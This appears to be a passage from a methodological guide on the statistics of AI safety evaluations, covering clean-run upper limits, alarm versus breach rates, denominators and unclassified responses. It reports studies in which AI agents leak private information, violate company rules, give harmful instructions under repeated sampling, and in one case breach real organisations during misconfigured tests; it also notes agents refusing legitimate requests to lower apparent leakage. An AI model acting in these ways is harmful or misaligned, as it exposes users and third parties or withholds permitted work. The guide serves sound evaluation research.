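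An evaluator who may want to extend the test can divide the 5% between the two stages. At 2.5% each, the model passes if it has no breaches in the first 72 trials, or only one in a total of 110.

Stopping early during a clean run does not invalidate the upper limit. If a model's true breach rate is 5%, an evaluator can wrongly claim that it is below 5% only after seeing at least 59 clean trials from the start, and the chance of that is below 5% whatever the plan was. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) studies a similar stopping rule, which ends the test after enough consecutive trials without the event. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the rule requires 598 such trials, which happens only about 0.25% of the time when the event's true rate is 1%.

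The clean run has to begin with the first trial. If the evaluator discards earlier results after each breach and restarts the count, any model that doesn't breach on every trial will eventually pass. A model that breaches in 5% of trials takes about 390 trials on average to produce 59 clean ones in a row.

Running trials until a breach appears biases the estimated breach rate upward. If the true rate is 10% and the evaluator reports one breach divided by the number of trials, the average reported rate is 26%, because some tests stop after one or two trials, giving rates of 100% or 50%. The standard upper limit is also higher than necessary in this design. When the first breach comes on trial 20, the 19 clean trials before it support a one-sided limit of 14.6%, whereas the standard calculation for 1 breach in 20 gives 21.6%. Readers can correct for this only if the evaluator reports the stopping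 rule.

### Choosing the number of trials from the interval width

An evaluator who wants to estimate a rate, rather than show that it is below a threshold, can start by deciding how wide an interval is acceptable. The table gives the full width of the 95% Wilson interval in percentage points.

| Trials | Observed rate 0% | Observed rate 10% | Observed rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8 | 38.6 | 52.7 |
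| 20 | 16.1 | 27.3 | 40.1 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 11.9 | 19.2 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 11.2 |

With ten trials, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with anything from 24% to 76%. For a width *w*, a good first estimate of the number of trials is 15.4 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*², where *p* is the expected rate. A width of 10 points takes about 140 trials at a rate of 10% and about 385 at 50%, which is the worst case. (Detecting a difference between two models usually takes many more.)

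A fixed interval width is a poor target when breaches are rare. An interval 10 percentage points wide is informative about a breach rate of 50% but nearly useless for a rate of 1%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin of error relative to the rate itself. A margin of half the rate in each direction requires about 15.4 × (1 − *p*)/*p* trials, where *p* is the breach rate. That is about 140 trials at a rate of 10% and 1,500 at 1%. At a rate of one in a million, the paper's calculations show that 15 to 20 million trials give a margin of roughly half the rate.

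### Which claims a clean benchmark supports

Kaur argues that safety benchmarks are neither worthless nor sufficient, and that evaluators can calculate which claims a given benchmark supports. The calculation compares an elevated harm rate with an acceptable one, which most of the paper sets at half the elevated rate. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For a clean run it is

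[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^*n*

For example, AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The probability that all 520 responses are harmless is 0.54% if the harm rate is 1% and 7.4% if it is 0.5%. A clean run therefore reduces the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of almost 14.

The number of clean trials needed depends on the elevated rate that the evaluator wants to rule out.

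| What a clean run achieves | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% | Elevated rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model at the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. That is enough to support every claim in the table at 1%, but only the weakest at 0.1% and none at 0.01%. A run with zero breaches still gives an upper limit on the breach rate, whatever the size of the suite. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%. How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers deploying an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the hundredfold reduction.

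The paper's most striking claim is less convincing. Comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a run of 520 prompts provides 3.779 bits of evidence if it has no harmful responses and 2.772 if it has one (a bit is a factor of two in the odds), and concludes that the clean run is 1.4 times as strong. Both results favour the lower rate. A run of 520 prompts would produce 5.2 harmful responses on average at 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%, so finding only one favours 0.5% by a factor of about 7. The comparison shows only that zero harms is more reassuring than one, not that good news outweighs bad news.

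Kaur acknowledges that, for this number of prompts, one harmful response counts against the model if the elevated rate is below about 0.27% and in its favor if the rate is higher. Below 0.13%, one harmful response is also stronger evidence than a clean run. So a harmful response counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean run only in the narrow range between the two rates.

The likelihood ratio is also limited because it compares only the two rates the evaluator chose. Running 520 trials without a breach is unlikely at both 0.5% and 1%, so the data suggest a rate below both.

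The conclusion about rare harms is more robust because it depends little on the choice of acceptable rate. Setting that rate to zero reduces the number of clean trials needed to halve the odds of a 1% harm rate from 138 to 69. For a 0.01% harm rate, it still takes about 6,900 clean trials, far more than the largest suite has.

Kaur proposes using a more discriminating test to get around the problem. A red-teaming campaign, in which testers adapt their attacks to the model's responses, might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 0.1%. But these success rates are illustrative, and measuring them requires reference models already known to be unsafe or safe. A campaign also counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the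 previous ones.

### From the test to deployment

Multiplying an upper limit by the number of uses gives the expected number of breaches if the true rate is at that limit. For a million uses, the result is about 139,000 breaches after 20 clean trials, 10,000 after 299 and 1,000 after 2,995. The true rate may be far lower, so these figures are not predictions, but clean tests of these sizes can't rule them out. An evaluator would need about 3 million clean trials to claim that a million uses would produce fewer than one breach on average.

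Even a very low rate of harmful responses matters when a model answers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. It would produce one harmful response a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

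The multiplication also assumes that the test prompts resemble actual use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A test made up of deliberate attacks may overstate the breach rate in ordinary use, but it may also miss the situations in which ordinary users trigger a breach. (The queries in the comparison came from ordinary use, so they do not show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.)

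### Forecasting breaches that the test did not produce

A trial that ends without a breach gives the same result whether the chance of one was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger deployment will be:

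1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, which gives a forecast for the worst of *n* deployment queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, this relationship is close to linear among the highest scores.

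The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

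The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. An evaluator could use such forecasts to decide where to test further, but they are too unreliable to replace an upper limit.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful response when a deployment samples one response per query. This probability is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all queries, and it can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts' average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

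Most of these experiments used a stand-in for harm, such as the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because the model can calculate that probability in a single pass. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 responses per query and counted those containing a keyword indicating useful instructions. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude for the worst query. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests and used the same kinds of queries, so the results do not show how well the method works with billions of queries or with attackers who change their approach. The forecasts also have no uncertainty estimates.

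Angell and colleagues offer a way to measure the probabilities themselves with less computation. They first showed that a few responses per request are not enough. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, with its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests received a harmful response. When the team sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one.

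Their method, *importance sampling*, draws responses from a version of the model altered to be less safe. To correct for the alteration, it weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If, for example, 50 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated harm probability for the original is 50/500 divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The team matched the estimates from ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

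The method needs access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on fairly small models answering single questions. Its estimates also depended heavily on wording. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated probability of harm was about one in a million, but for a paraphrase it was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the probability of harm for other prompts.

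Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates, including those of Jones and Angell, come with no guarantee of accuracy. They instead search for harmful continuations, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability if the grader correctly identifies harmful responses. In one test, ordinary sampling from Llama 3.2 3B found no harmful response to a prompt about making an explosive, so the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0% to 5.2%. Using the search with the same amount of computation, they showed that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. This rules out the claim that the model never gives a harmful response to the prompt, but it does not lower the upper limit, which still depends on the number of clean trials.

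## Choosing between an alarm share and an alarm rate

The intervals and upper limits above all use the full number of trials as the denominator. The alarm share and many published percentages use a smaller denominator because they leave out the responses that the grader could not classify.

A reader who knows the classified fraction can convert an alarm share into an alarm rate:

alarm rate = alarm share × classified fraction

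Condition A, the invented test, had 12 alarms, 4 breaches and 24 unclassified responses. Its alarm rate (12/40) equals its alarm share (12/16) times the fraction of responses classified (16/40), or 0.30 = 0.75 × 0.40. The share is never lower than the rate, and the ratio between them depends only on the classified fraction. If the grader classifies 98% of responses, the share is 1.02 times the rate and the choice hardly matters, but if it classifies 40%, as in condition A, the share is 2.5 times the rate.

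Readers can infer almost nothing about the alarm rate from a report that gives only the alarm share. In a test of 40 trials, an alarm share of 75% could come from 3 alarms and 1 breach (an alarm rate of 7.5%) or from 30 alarms and 10 breaches (an alarm rate of 75%).

### Intervals for a share

In condition A, the 95% Wilson interval is 18.1% to 45.4% for the alarm rate and 50.5% to 89.8% for the alarm share. The intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same 12 alarms. If they estimated the same quantity, at least one would almost certainly be wrong.

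The confidence intervals for an alarm rate and an alarm share can differ without contradiction because they estimate different quantities. The alarm rate estimates the probability that a trial ends in an alarm. The alarm share estimates the probability that a response is an alarm, given that it is either an alarm or a breach. If the model raises an alarm in 30% of trials, breaches in 10% and does neither in 60%, the true alarm rate is 30% and the true alarm share is 75%. An interval for the rate that contains 30% and an interval for the share that contains 75% are both correct, even if they don't overlap.

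The interval for the share uses the 16 classified responses as *n*, not the 40 trials. To see why, suppose each trial ends in an alarm with probability *a* and in a breach with probability *b*. A classified response is then an alarm with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Given 16 classified responses, the number of alarms follows a binomial distribution with 16 trials and that probability. The other 24 responses provide no information about this probability. The number of classified responses would vary if the evaluator repeated the test, but a method with good coverage at every possible number also has good coverage overall.

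An evaluator who puts 75% and *n* = 40 into the Wilson formula gets an interval from 59.8% to 85.8%, which is 26 points wide. The correct interval is 39 points wide. The mistake is easy to make because 40 is the sample size in the test's description.

The identity applies to the estimates and to the true values, but not to the limits of an interval. Multiplying the limits for the share by 0.40 gives 20.2% to 35.9%, which is much narrower than the correct interval for the alarm rate because it ignores the uncertainty in the classified fraction. That fraction is estimated from 40 trials and has an interval from 26.3% to 55.4%.

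A share also needs a larger test than a rate. By the earlier planning approximation, an interval 20 points wide around a share of 75% requires about 72 classified responses. If the grader classifies only 40% of responses, the evaluator has to run about 180 trials to get 72.

### Two conditions that rank differently

Suppose the evaluator changes the model's instructions and runs another 40 trials (condition B), and the grader records 16 alarms, 8 breaches and 16 unclassified responses.

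| Figure, with 95% Wilson interval | Condition A (invented) | Condition B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | 12/40 = 30% (18.1% to 45.4%) | 16/40 = 40% (26.3% to 55.4%) |
| Alarm share | 12/16 = 75% (50.5% to 89.8%) | 16/24 = 67% (46.7% to 82.0%) |
| Breach rate | 4/40 = 10% (4.0% to 23.1%) | 8/40 = 20% (10.5% to 34.8%) |
| Classified fraction | 16/40 = 40% | 24/40 = 60% |

Condition B has the higher alarm rate and the lower alarm share. An evaluator who wants to show that the new instructions help can publish the alarm rate, and one who wants to show that they hurt can publish the share. (With 40 trials each, chance could easily account for either difference.)

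The ranking reverses because condition B has four more alarms and four more breaches than condition A. The extra alarms raise the alarm rate, but the eight extra responses lower the alarm share because condition A has three alarms per breach. In general, the condition with the lower share has the higher rate whenever its classified fraction is higher by a larger factor than its share is lower. Here, the classified fraction is 1.5 times as high in B, while the share is only 1.125 times as high in A.

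The alarm share can also change when the number of alarms does not. If three of the four breaches in condition A had been unclassified responses instead, the share would have risen from 75% (12 of 16) to 92% (12 of 13). This increase would not show that the model was more vigilant, because it would come entirely from fewer breaches.

### What each figure is good for

A company that wants to rely on a model to report problems needs the alarm rate. If the model responds to a missing approval with a vague question, nobody learns that the approval is missing, so that trial belongs in the denominator. To estimate how many breaches to expect in deployment, the company likewise needs the breach rate over all trials.

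The alarm share is useful for measuring how a model's decisive responses divide between reporting the problem and causing it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can matter. In its enterprise software tests, GPT-6 Astra violated the rules in 22% of its runs and Amazon's Nova Pro in 23%. But 64 of Nova Pro's 122 runs contained neither a violation nor correct work, compared with 8 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra. Among the remaining runs, GPT-6 Astra did the task correctly in 77% (88 of 115) and Nova Pro in 52% (30 of 58). The violation rates don't reflect this difference because Nova Pro avoided many violations by getting little done.

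A share is also appropriate when responses are missing for reasons unrelated to the model. If a server failure had cut off all 24 unclassified trials in condition A before the model saw the scenario, only 16 trials would have taken place, and the 75% would be their alarm rate.

Excluding a trial because of something the model did is harder to justify. If a model stalls or refuses whenever it is likely to breach, excluding those trials can remove the ones where a breach was most likely from the denominator. If all trials are counted, however, a model that refuses everything has a breach rate of zero, which may look like good judgement.

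Goel and Gurevych (2026) had to choose between these two problems in *Capable but Careless*, which tests whether agents that operate a user's email, calendar and other applications disclose private information to the wrong person. Each of 15 agents handled the same 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a status update. They counted an output as a leak if it contained any item the recipient should not have seen. They report the leakage rate over all requests and an "engaged" leakage rate, which is the overall rate divided by the fraction of requests the agent did not refuse.

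The study's main measure was engaged leakage, the share of non-refused requests on which a model leaked, because the requests were legitimate and refusing one is a different kind of failure. Engaged leakage was 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32.4% for GPT-5.4. Their leakage rates over all requests were closer, at 13.7% and 18.8%, because GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7%.

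The measure also helped test safety instructions, because an instruction that made an agent refuse more often would lower its overall leakage even if the agent got no better at deciding what to share. The three instructions that Goel and Gurevych tried cut average engaged leakage from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents also completed more of their tasks, so refusals do not explain the improvement.

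For a user whose only concern is how often private information gets out, the overall rate is still the right one. The two measures can disagree about which agent is worse:

| Agent | Leakage over all requests | Refused | Engaged leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.8% | 16.2% | 78.5% |

Kimi-K2.6 leaked less often overall but more often when it engaged, the same reversal as in conditions A and B, this time in real data. This is weak evidence about the agents, since the Wilson intervals for engaged leakage overlap almost entirely (about 71% to 87% and 69% to 86%). Both rankings could be due to chance.

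### How much the excluded trials can matter

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, contains an extreme example. It concerns correct answers rather than breaches, but the arithmetic is the same. One task asks a model to identify the root cause of a software vulnerability, and the benchmark's scoring rule excludes answers that its program cannot parse. Google's Gemma-4 gave two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so it scored 100.0% under the benchmark's rule and 0.2% over all questions.

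The classified fraction was 0.2%, so the share was 500 times the rate. An interval with the correct *n* would have shown readers how uncertain the share was, because the Wilson interval for 2 of 2 is 34% to 100%. For 2 of 1,000, it is 0.05% to 0.73%.

Neither score measures what Gemma-4 knows about vulnerabilities. The model scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, settings and answer extraction. The score over all trials accurately measures how often the original set-up produced a correct, readable answer, but it is badly wrong as a measure of the model's ability. When most responses are unclassified, the evaluator has to find out why before either percentage is much use.

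The audit found the same exclusion in another benchmark's task on scoring vulnerability severity, where it affected nine of the ten models. Counting each unreadable answer as the largest possible error lowered the affected models' scores by a median of 55.9 percentage points. Berriche and colleagues also warn against averaging scores from tasks that use different denominators. A percentage of all questions and a percentage of readable answers look alike in a table, but their average has no clear meaning.

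Sadon and colleagues also excluded trials, with much less effect. They gave 19 models 41 office tasks three times each, for 2,337 runs, and left out 33 runs that produced no usable answer. The violation rate was 39.8% (918 of 2,304), and it would have been 39.3% with all runs in the denominator. The two figures are close because the classified fraction was 98.6%.

The exclusions could still affect individual models. As Sadon and colleagues point out, their rule favours a model that refuses to start a hard task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to start one task in all three runs. Excluding those runs left 26 violations in 120 runs, or 22%. Counting the refusals as violations would raise the rate to 24%. That would be harsh, because the task was to delete records that company policy required employees to keep, and the correct response was to refuse the deletion. Counting the refusals as clean runs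 would lower the rate to 21%. The rule therefore favours Claude Opus 5.5 only if the refusals deserve to count as failures. All three figures are well inside the published 95% interval of 15% to 29%.

Comparing models raises a further problem, because two models may leave different prompts unanswered. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often Qwen3 models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests with reasoning mode on and off. They calculated the unsafe rate from recorded answers only. They recommend also reporting the fraction of responses that contain an answer, because a missing answer is not a successful refusal.

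Reasoning raised the unsafe rate at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Some of that increase could have come from a change in which prompts received an answer, so Latif and colleagues repeated the comparison using only prompts that had answers both with and without reasoning. The increases were then 1.7 to 9.2 points, so differences in the missing answers do not explain the result. Any evaluator who uses the same prompts in both conditions can do this check without running new trials.

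### Numerators that include excluded trials

In a proper share, every trial in the numerator is also in the denominator. The "risk leakage index" in *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does not meet this condition. The paper's Chinese-language safety benchmark labels each response safe, unsafe or disputed. The index counts all responses that expose a specified risk, including disputed ones, but divides by the number of safe and unsafe responses only.

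Suppose an evaluator did the same in condition A, counting every response that mentions the problem. If six of the unclassified responses mention it briefly, adding them to the 12 alarms gives 18 divided by 16, or 113%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their index is not a probability and can exceed 100%.

In their data, the difference was small, because only 465 of 37,660 responses were disputed. But disputed responses made up 14% of the responses to prompts that hid the request in encoded text, so an index for those prompts alone could be much further off. Such an index is not a proportion, so no interval for a proportion is valid for it.

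Readers can use the identity to check published figures for this problem. Goel and Gurevych ran a smaller experiment in which agents had to click through the applications themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 11 of 50 runs (22%), including 8 of the 10 runs that counted as engaged (80%). Multiplying 80% by the engaged fraction, 10/50, gives only 16%. The other 6 percentage points come from three runs that contained a leak but did not count as engaged.

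The 80% figure excludes those three leaks. Goel and Gurevych describe a run in which an agent disclosed medical information during a calendar action that failed, the kind of leak that a score based on completed tasks misses. They also note that a stricter denominator, containing only runs that passed the task check, would give 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from seven runs. The same experiment can therefore yield 22%, 80% or 100%. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 10 is 49% to 94%.

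### Trials that could not have produced the outcome

A denominator can also be too large. If the evaluator added 60 trials to condition A from a scenario with nothing to report and no forbidden action to take, the alarm rate would fall from 30% to 12% and the breach rate from 10% to 4%, even though the model's behavior in the original scenario had not changed.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its review covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Three in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from roughly 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

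A run can end in such a breach only if the model has some way to reach outside systems. Runs without one enlarge the denominator but can never add to the numerator. If, to take an invented number, only 2,000 of the runs had such a connection, the rate among them would be 0.15%, about 70 times higher. The interval gives no hint of this. (If several runs took part in breaching the same organisation, three is not a count of trials either.)

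The rate over all runs indicates how often a testing programme of this kind leads to a real breach, which matters to the organisations exposed to it. It is a poor estimate of how often a model would break in given the opportunity.

The same fault can make a model look incapable. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the scoring script allowed only five tokens (fragments of words) per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The script then searched the error messages for answers, and accidental matches gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

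Evaluators can avoid the problem by recording whether each trial gave the model an opportunity to show the behavior being tested. Sadon and colleagues placed false or misleading messages in company records to see whether models would believe them. Each message contained text that appeared nowhere else, so a program could check whether the model had received the message or never saw it. Only runs in which the model saw the message are evidence of whether it resists being misled.

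However, the number of opportunities sometimes depends on the model. A model that searches more thoroughly will find more of the misleading messages and so have more chances to follow one. Its rate per opportunity could be lower than another model's even though its rate over all runs is higher. In that case, the evaluator needs both rates and the number of runs each is based on.

### The share of alarms that are correct

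*Precision* is the proportion of alarms that point to a real problem, so its denominator is the number of alarms. It is a separate figure from the alarm share, and an alarm share of 75% does not mean that 75% of the alarms were right.

Condition A provides no measure of false alarms because every trial contains a problem. Sadon and colleagues include some trials without a problem, which they call safe twins. A safe twin resembles a task in which the requested action is improper, but in the twin the company's records support the action, and a model that refuses it fails.

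Precision also depends on how common real problems are:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Prevalence is the fraction of cases with a real problem, and the detection rate is the alarm rate in those cases. This example uses condition A's 30% alarm rate as the detection rate and assumes a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 2%. With these rates, 94% of alarms are correct if half of all cases contain a problem, but only 13% are correct if 1% of cases do, even though the model behaves the same way.

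Most tests contain a far higher proportion of problems than ordinary work does, so precision measured in a test usually overstates precision in ordinary work. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested how well language models check calculations in medical physics, such as radiation doses. Half of the calculations contained an error. The five best models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. At those limits, 96% of the alarms in the test would be correct, but only about 20% would be if 1% of calculations were wrong.

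The weaker models do much worse. Nusrat estimates that, at the same 1% error rate, at most 9% of the alarms from weaker models shown only the final result of a calculation would be correct. A physicist would have to investigate at least ten false alarms for every real error.

Precision and the detection rate can also rank safety judges, which are programs that flag unsafe responses, differently. Yang and colleagues tested seven of them. On responses to disguised harmful requests, WildGuard had the highest precision, 65.0%, but caught only 23.1% of the unsafe responses. PolyGuard caught 43.5%, but its precision was 13.7%. About 20% of the responses were unsafe, so a response that PolyGuard flagged was less likely to be unsafe than one picked at random.

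## Handling responses that could not be classified

In condition A, the invented test, 24 of the 40 responses are unclassified. An evaluator should treat each one according to why the grader could not classify it.

### Sorting responses by cause

| Cause | What to do | Effect on the rates |
|---|---|---|
| The model did neither thing, e.g. asked a vague question | Nothing more | Stays in the denominator as "neither" |
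| The model refused the task | Check whether the refusal also flags the problem, which would make it an alarm | Otherwise stays as "neither", with refusals counted separately |
| The output limit cut the response off | Let the model continue, or run every trial again with a higher limit | Stays in the denominator, outcome unknown until completed |
| A program could not read the grader's output | Grade the same response again | Stays in the denominator, outcome unknown until regraded |
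| The provider's service failed before the model responded | Rerun the trial with the same prompt and settings | The rerun replaces the failed attempt |
| The response is ambiguous | Ask a second grader | Stays in the denominator, outcome unknown if the graders cannot settle it |

A provider failure justifies replacing a single trial because the failure is unrelated to what the model would have done. Trials in which a content filter blocks the response should stay in the sample, because the filter is most likely to block the responses the test is designed to detect.

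Rerunning only the cut-off responses from scratch biases the results. If the evaluator repeats each one until it fits within the limit, short responses replace long ones, and behaviour that takes many steps is underrepresented in the data. A cut-off response may also contain enough to classify it. An agent that made the forbidden change before reaching the limit has committed a breach, whatever it would have written next.

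If the grading program is at fault, the evaluator should fix it and regrade every response, including those already labelled. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation sway a language model's next yes-or-no judgement. The first grading program had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first. Temkit then applied a symmetric version to all 75,898 responses collected by then. It changed 1,643 labels from "no" to "yes" but only 325 from unreadable to "yes", so regrading the unreadable responses alone would have missed most of the error.

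### Fixing the rule in advance

An evaluator who waits for the results before deciding how to handle the 24 unclassified responses can report that the model raised the alarm in either 30% or 75% of trials. Rereading unclassified responses only in the condition with the disappointing result is harder for readers to spot. Each new grade may be correct, but mistakes in the other condition remain uncorrected.

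Reruns also need a rule, written before the test, for how many retries a failed trial gets and which response counts. A full disk interrupted Temkit's run of one model, Qwen3 30B, and two copies of the restart script then ran at the same time, which left 2,186 duplicate responses. Keeping the first response in each pair gave an effect size (the average shift in the model's verdicts divided by the standard deviation) of 0.10, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Keeping the last response gave 0.22 and choosing at random gave 0.17, both significant. Temkit used the first responses and disclosed the other results.

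### A third outcome or an unknown one

If the model neither raised an alarm nor committed a breach in any of the 24 unclassified trials, no outcomes are missing. The alarm rate is 12/40 (30%), the breach rate is 4/40 (10%), and the intervals computed earlier apply. If the outcomes of those trials are unknown, the data only put bounds on the two rates.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed a single safety fact in a scenario, such as whether a rule permits an upload, and recorded the model's next action. In some versions the model could take the proposed action, choose a different one, or stop. The study kept different actions and stops in the denominator as valid outcomes and excluded only malformed outputs.

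It is harder to decide how to treat Temkit's unreadable responses, because many of them were conditional answers such as "This depends on ...". Such an answer is a known outcome other than "no" when measuring how often the model answers "no", but an unknown outcome when measuring which answer the model would give if it had to choose. Temkit treated these outcomes as unknown and excluded the responses.

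Anthropic's February 2026 risk report treated an unknown answer as a known one. Its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research was a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five participants initially chose something other than the lowest option, "unlikely" (a chance below 50%). Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

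METR, an outside evaluator, found that one of the five had never directly said so. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. That makes 15 negative answers and one unknown instead of 16 negatives, so the share of participants who thought the model met the threshold is between 0% and 6%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it dropped the criticism from an updated version of its review.

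METR rated the miscount a significant issue and the selective follow-up a minor one, although the follow-up changed four answers and the miscount only one. Anthropic did not ask the eleven participants who had answered "unlikely" whether they too had misread the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. In its May 2026 summary, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this conclusion on outside evidence and considered the report's own evidence inadequate.

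### Worst-case bounds

The evaluator calculates *worst-case bounds* by counting every unknown outcome as a no, then counting every one as a yes. If none of the 24 unclassified responses in condition A was an alarm, the alarm rate is 12/40, or 30%. If all of them were, it is 36/40, or 90%. The breach rate is between 4/40 (10%) and 28/40 (70%). The gap between the bounds always equals the fraction of trials with an unknown outcome, which is 60% here.

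Sorting the responses by cause is often the easiest way to narrow the bounds. If reviewers find from the log that the model refused, or neither raised an alarm nor committed a breach, in 14 of the 24 unclassified trials, only 10 outcomes are unknown. The alarm rate is then between 30% and 55%, and the breach rate between 10% and 35%.

The bounds describe only these 40 trials. To allow for chance as well, the evaluator can combine the lower 95% limit for the lowest possible rate with the upper 95% limit for the highest. With all 24 outcomes unknown, the interval for the alarm rate runs from 18% (the lower Wilson limit for 12 of 40) to 96% (the upper Wilson limit for 36 of 40). The interval for the breach rate runs from 4% to 82%. Even with 4,000 trials in the same proportions, the interval for the alarm rate would still run from 29% to 91%.

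Guido Imbens and Charles Manski showed in 2004 that such an interval is wider than necessary. It is built to contain both bounds, but the evaluator only needs it to contain the true rate, which cannot be close to both ends at once. If the true alarm rate is 30%, the realistic error is a lower limit above 30%, because the upper limit is far away. Each end can therefore use the full 5% chance of error, and the multiplier falls from 1.96 to 1.645. In general, the multiplier *C* is the solution of

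Φ(*C* + *Δ*/*s*) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *Δ* is the distance between the bounds and *s* is the larger of their two standard errors. If *Δ* is zero, *C* is 1.96. In condition A, *Δ*/*s* is 0.60/0.072, or about 8, which is large enough for *C* to reach 1.645. With 12 alarms and a single unclassified response in 40 trials, *C* would be about 1.82.

Imbens and Manski used ordinary standard errors, but their multiplier also works in the Wilson formula. The interval for the alarm rate becomes 19.7% to 95.4%, only about 2 percentage points narrower than before. Almost all of its width comes from the 24 unknown outcomes, so a better formula can't narrow it much.

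An evaluator who only wants to claim that a rate is above some value may not need to resolve the unclassified responses. The lower limit for the alarm rate is 18% whether the 24 outcomes are unknown or known to be neither alarms nor breaches. However, the evaluator cannot claim that the breach rate is low, because the unknown outcomes raise its upper limit to 82%.

### When dropping them is harmless

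An evaluator who drops the 24 unclassified responses and presents the alarm share as the rate over all trials assumes that those responses would divide between alarms and breaches in the same proportion as the classified ones. In condition A, that means 18 alarms and 6 breaches among the 24, for a total of 30 alarms in 40 trials, or 75%. This also assumes that every trial ended in either an alarm or a breach.

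Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if the chance of losing one is the same for every trial. Dropping them then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Outcomes are *missing at random* if that chance depends on something the evaluator recorded, such as the prompt, but not on the outcome among trials with the same prompt. The evaluator then has to adjust the estimate.

Suppose half of the trials in condition A use short scenarios and half use long ones. The grader classifies 12 of the short trials (11 alarms and 1 breach) but only 4 of the long ones (1 alarm and 3 breaches). The pooled alarm share is 75%, but the share is 92% for short trials and 25% for long ones. Each length makes up half of the trials, so the adjusted share is the average of the two, 58%.

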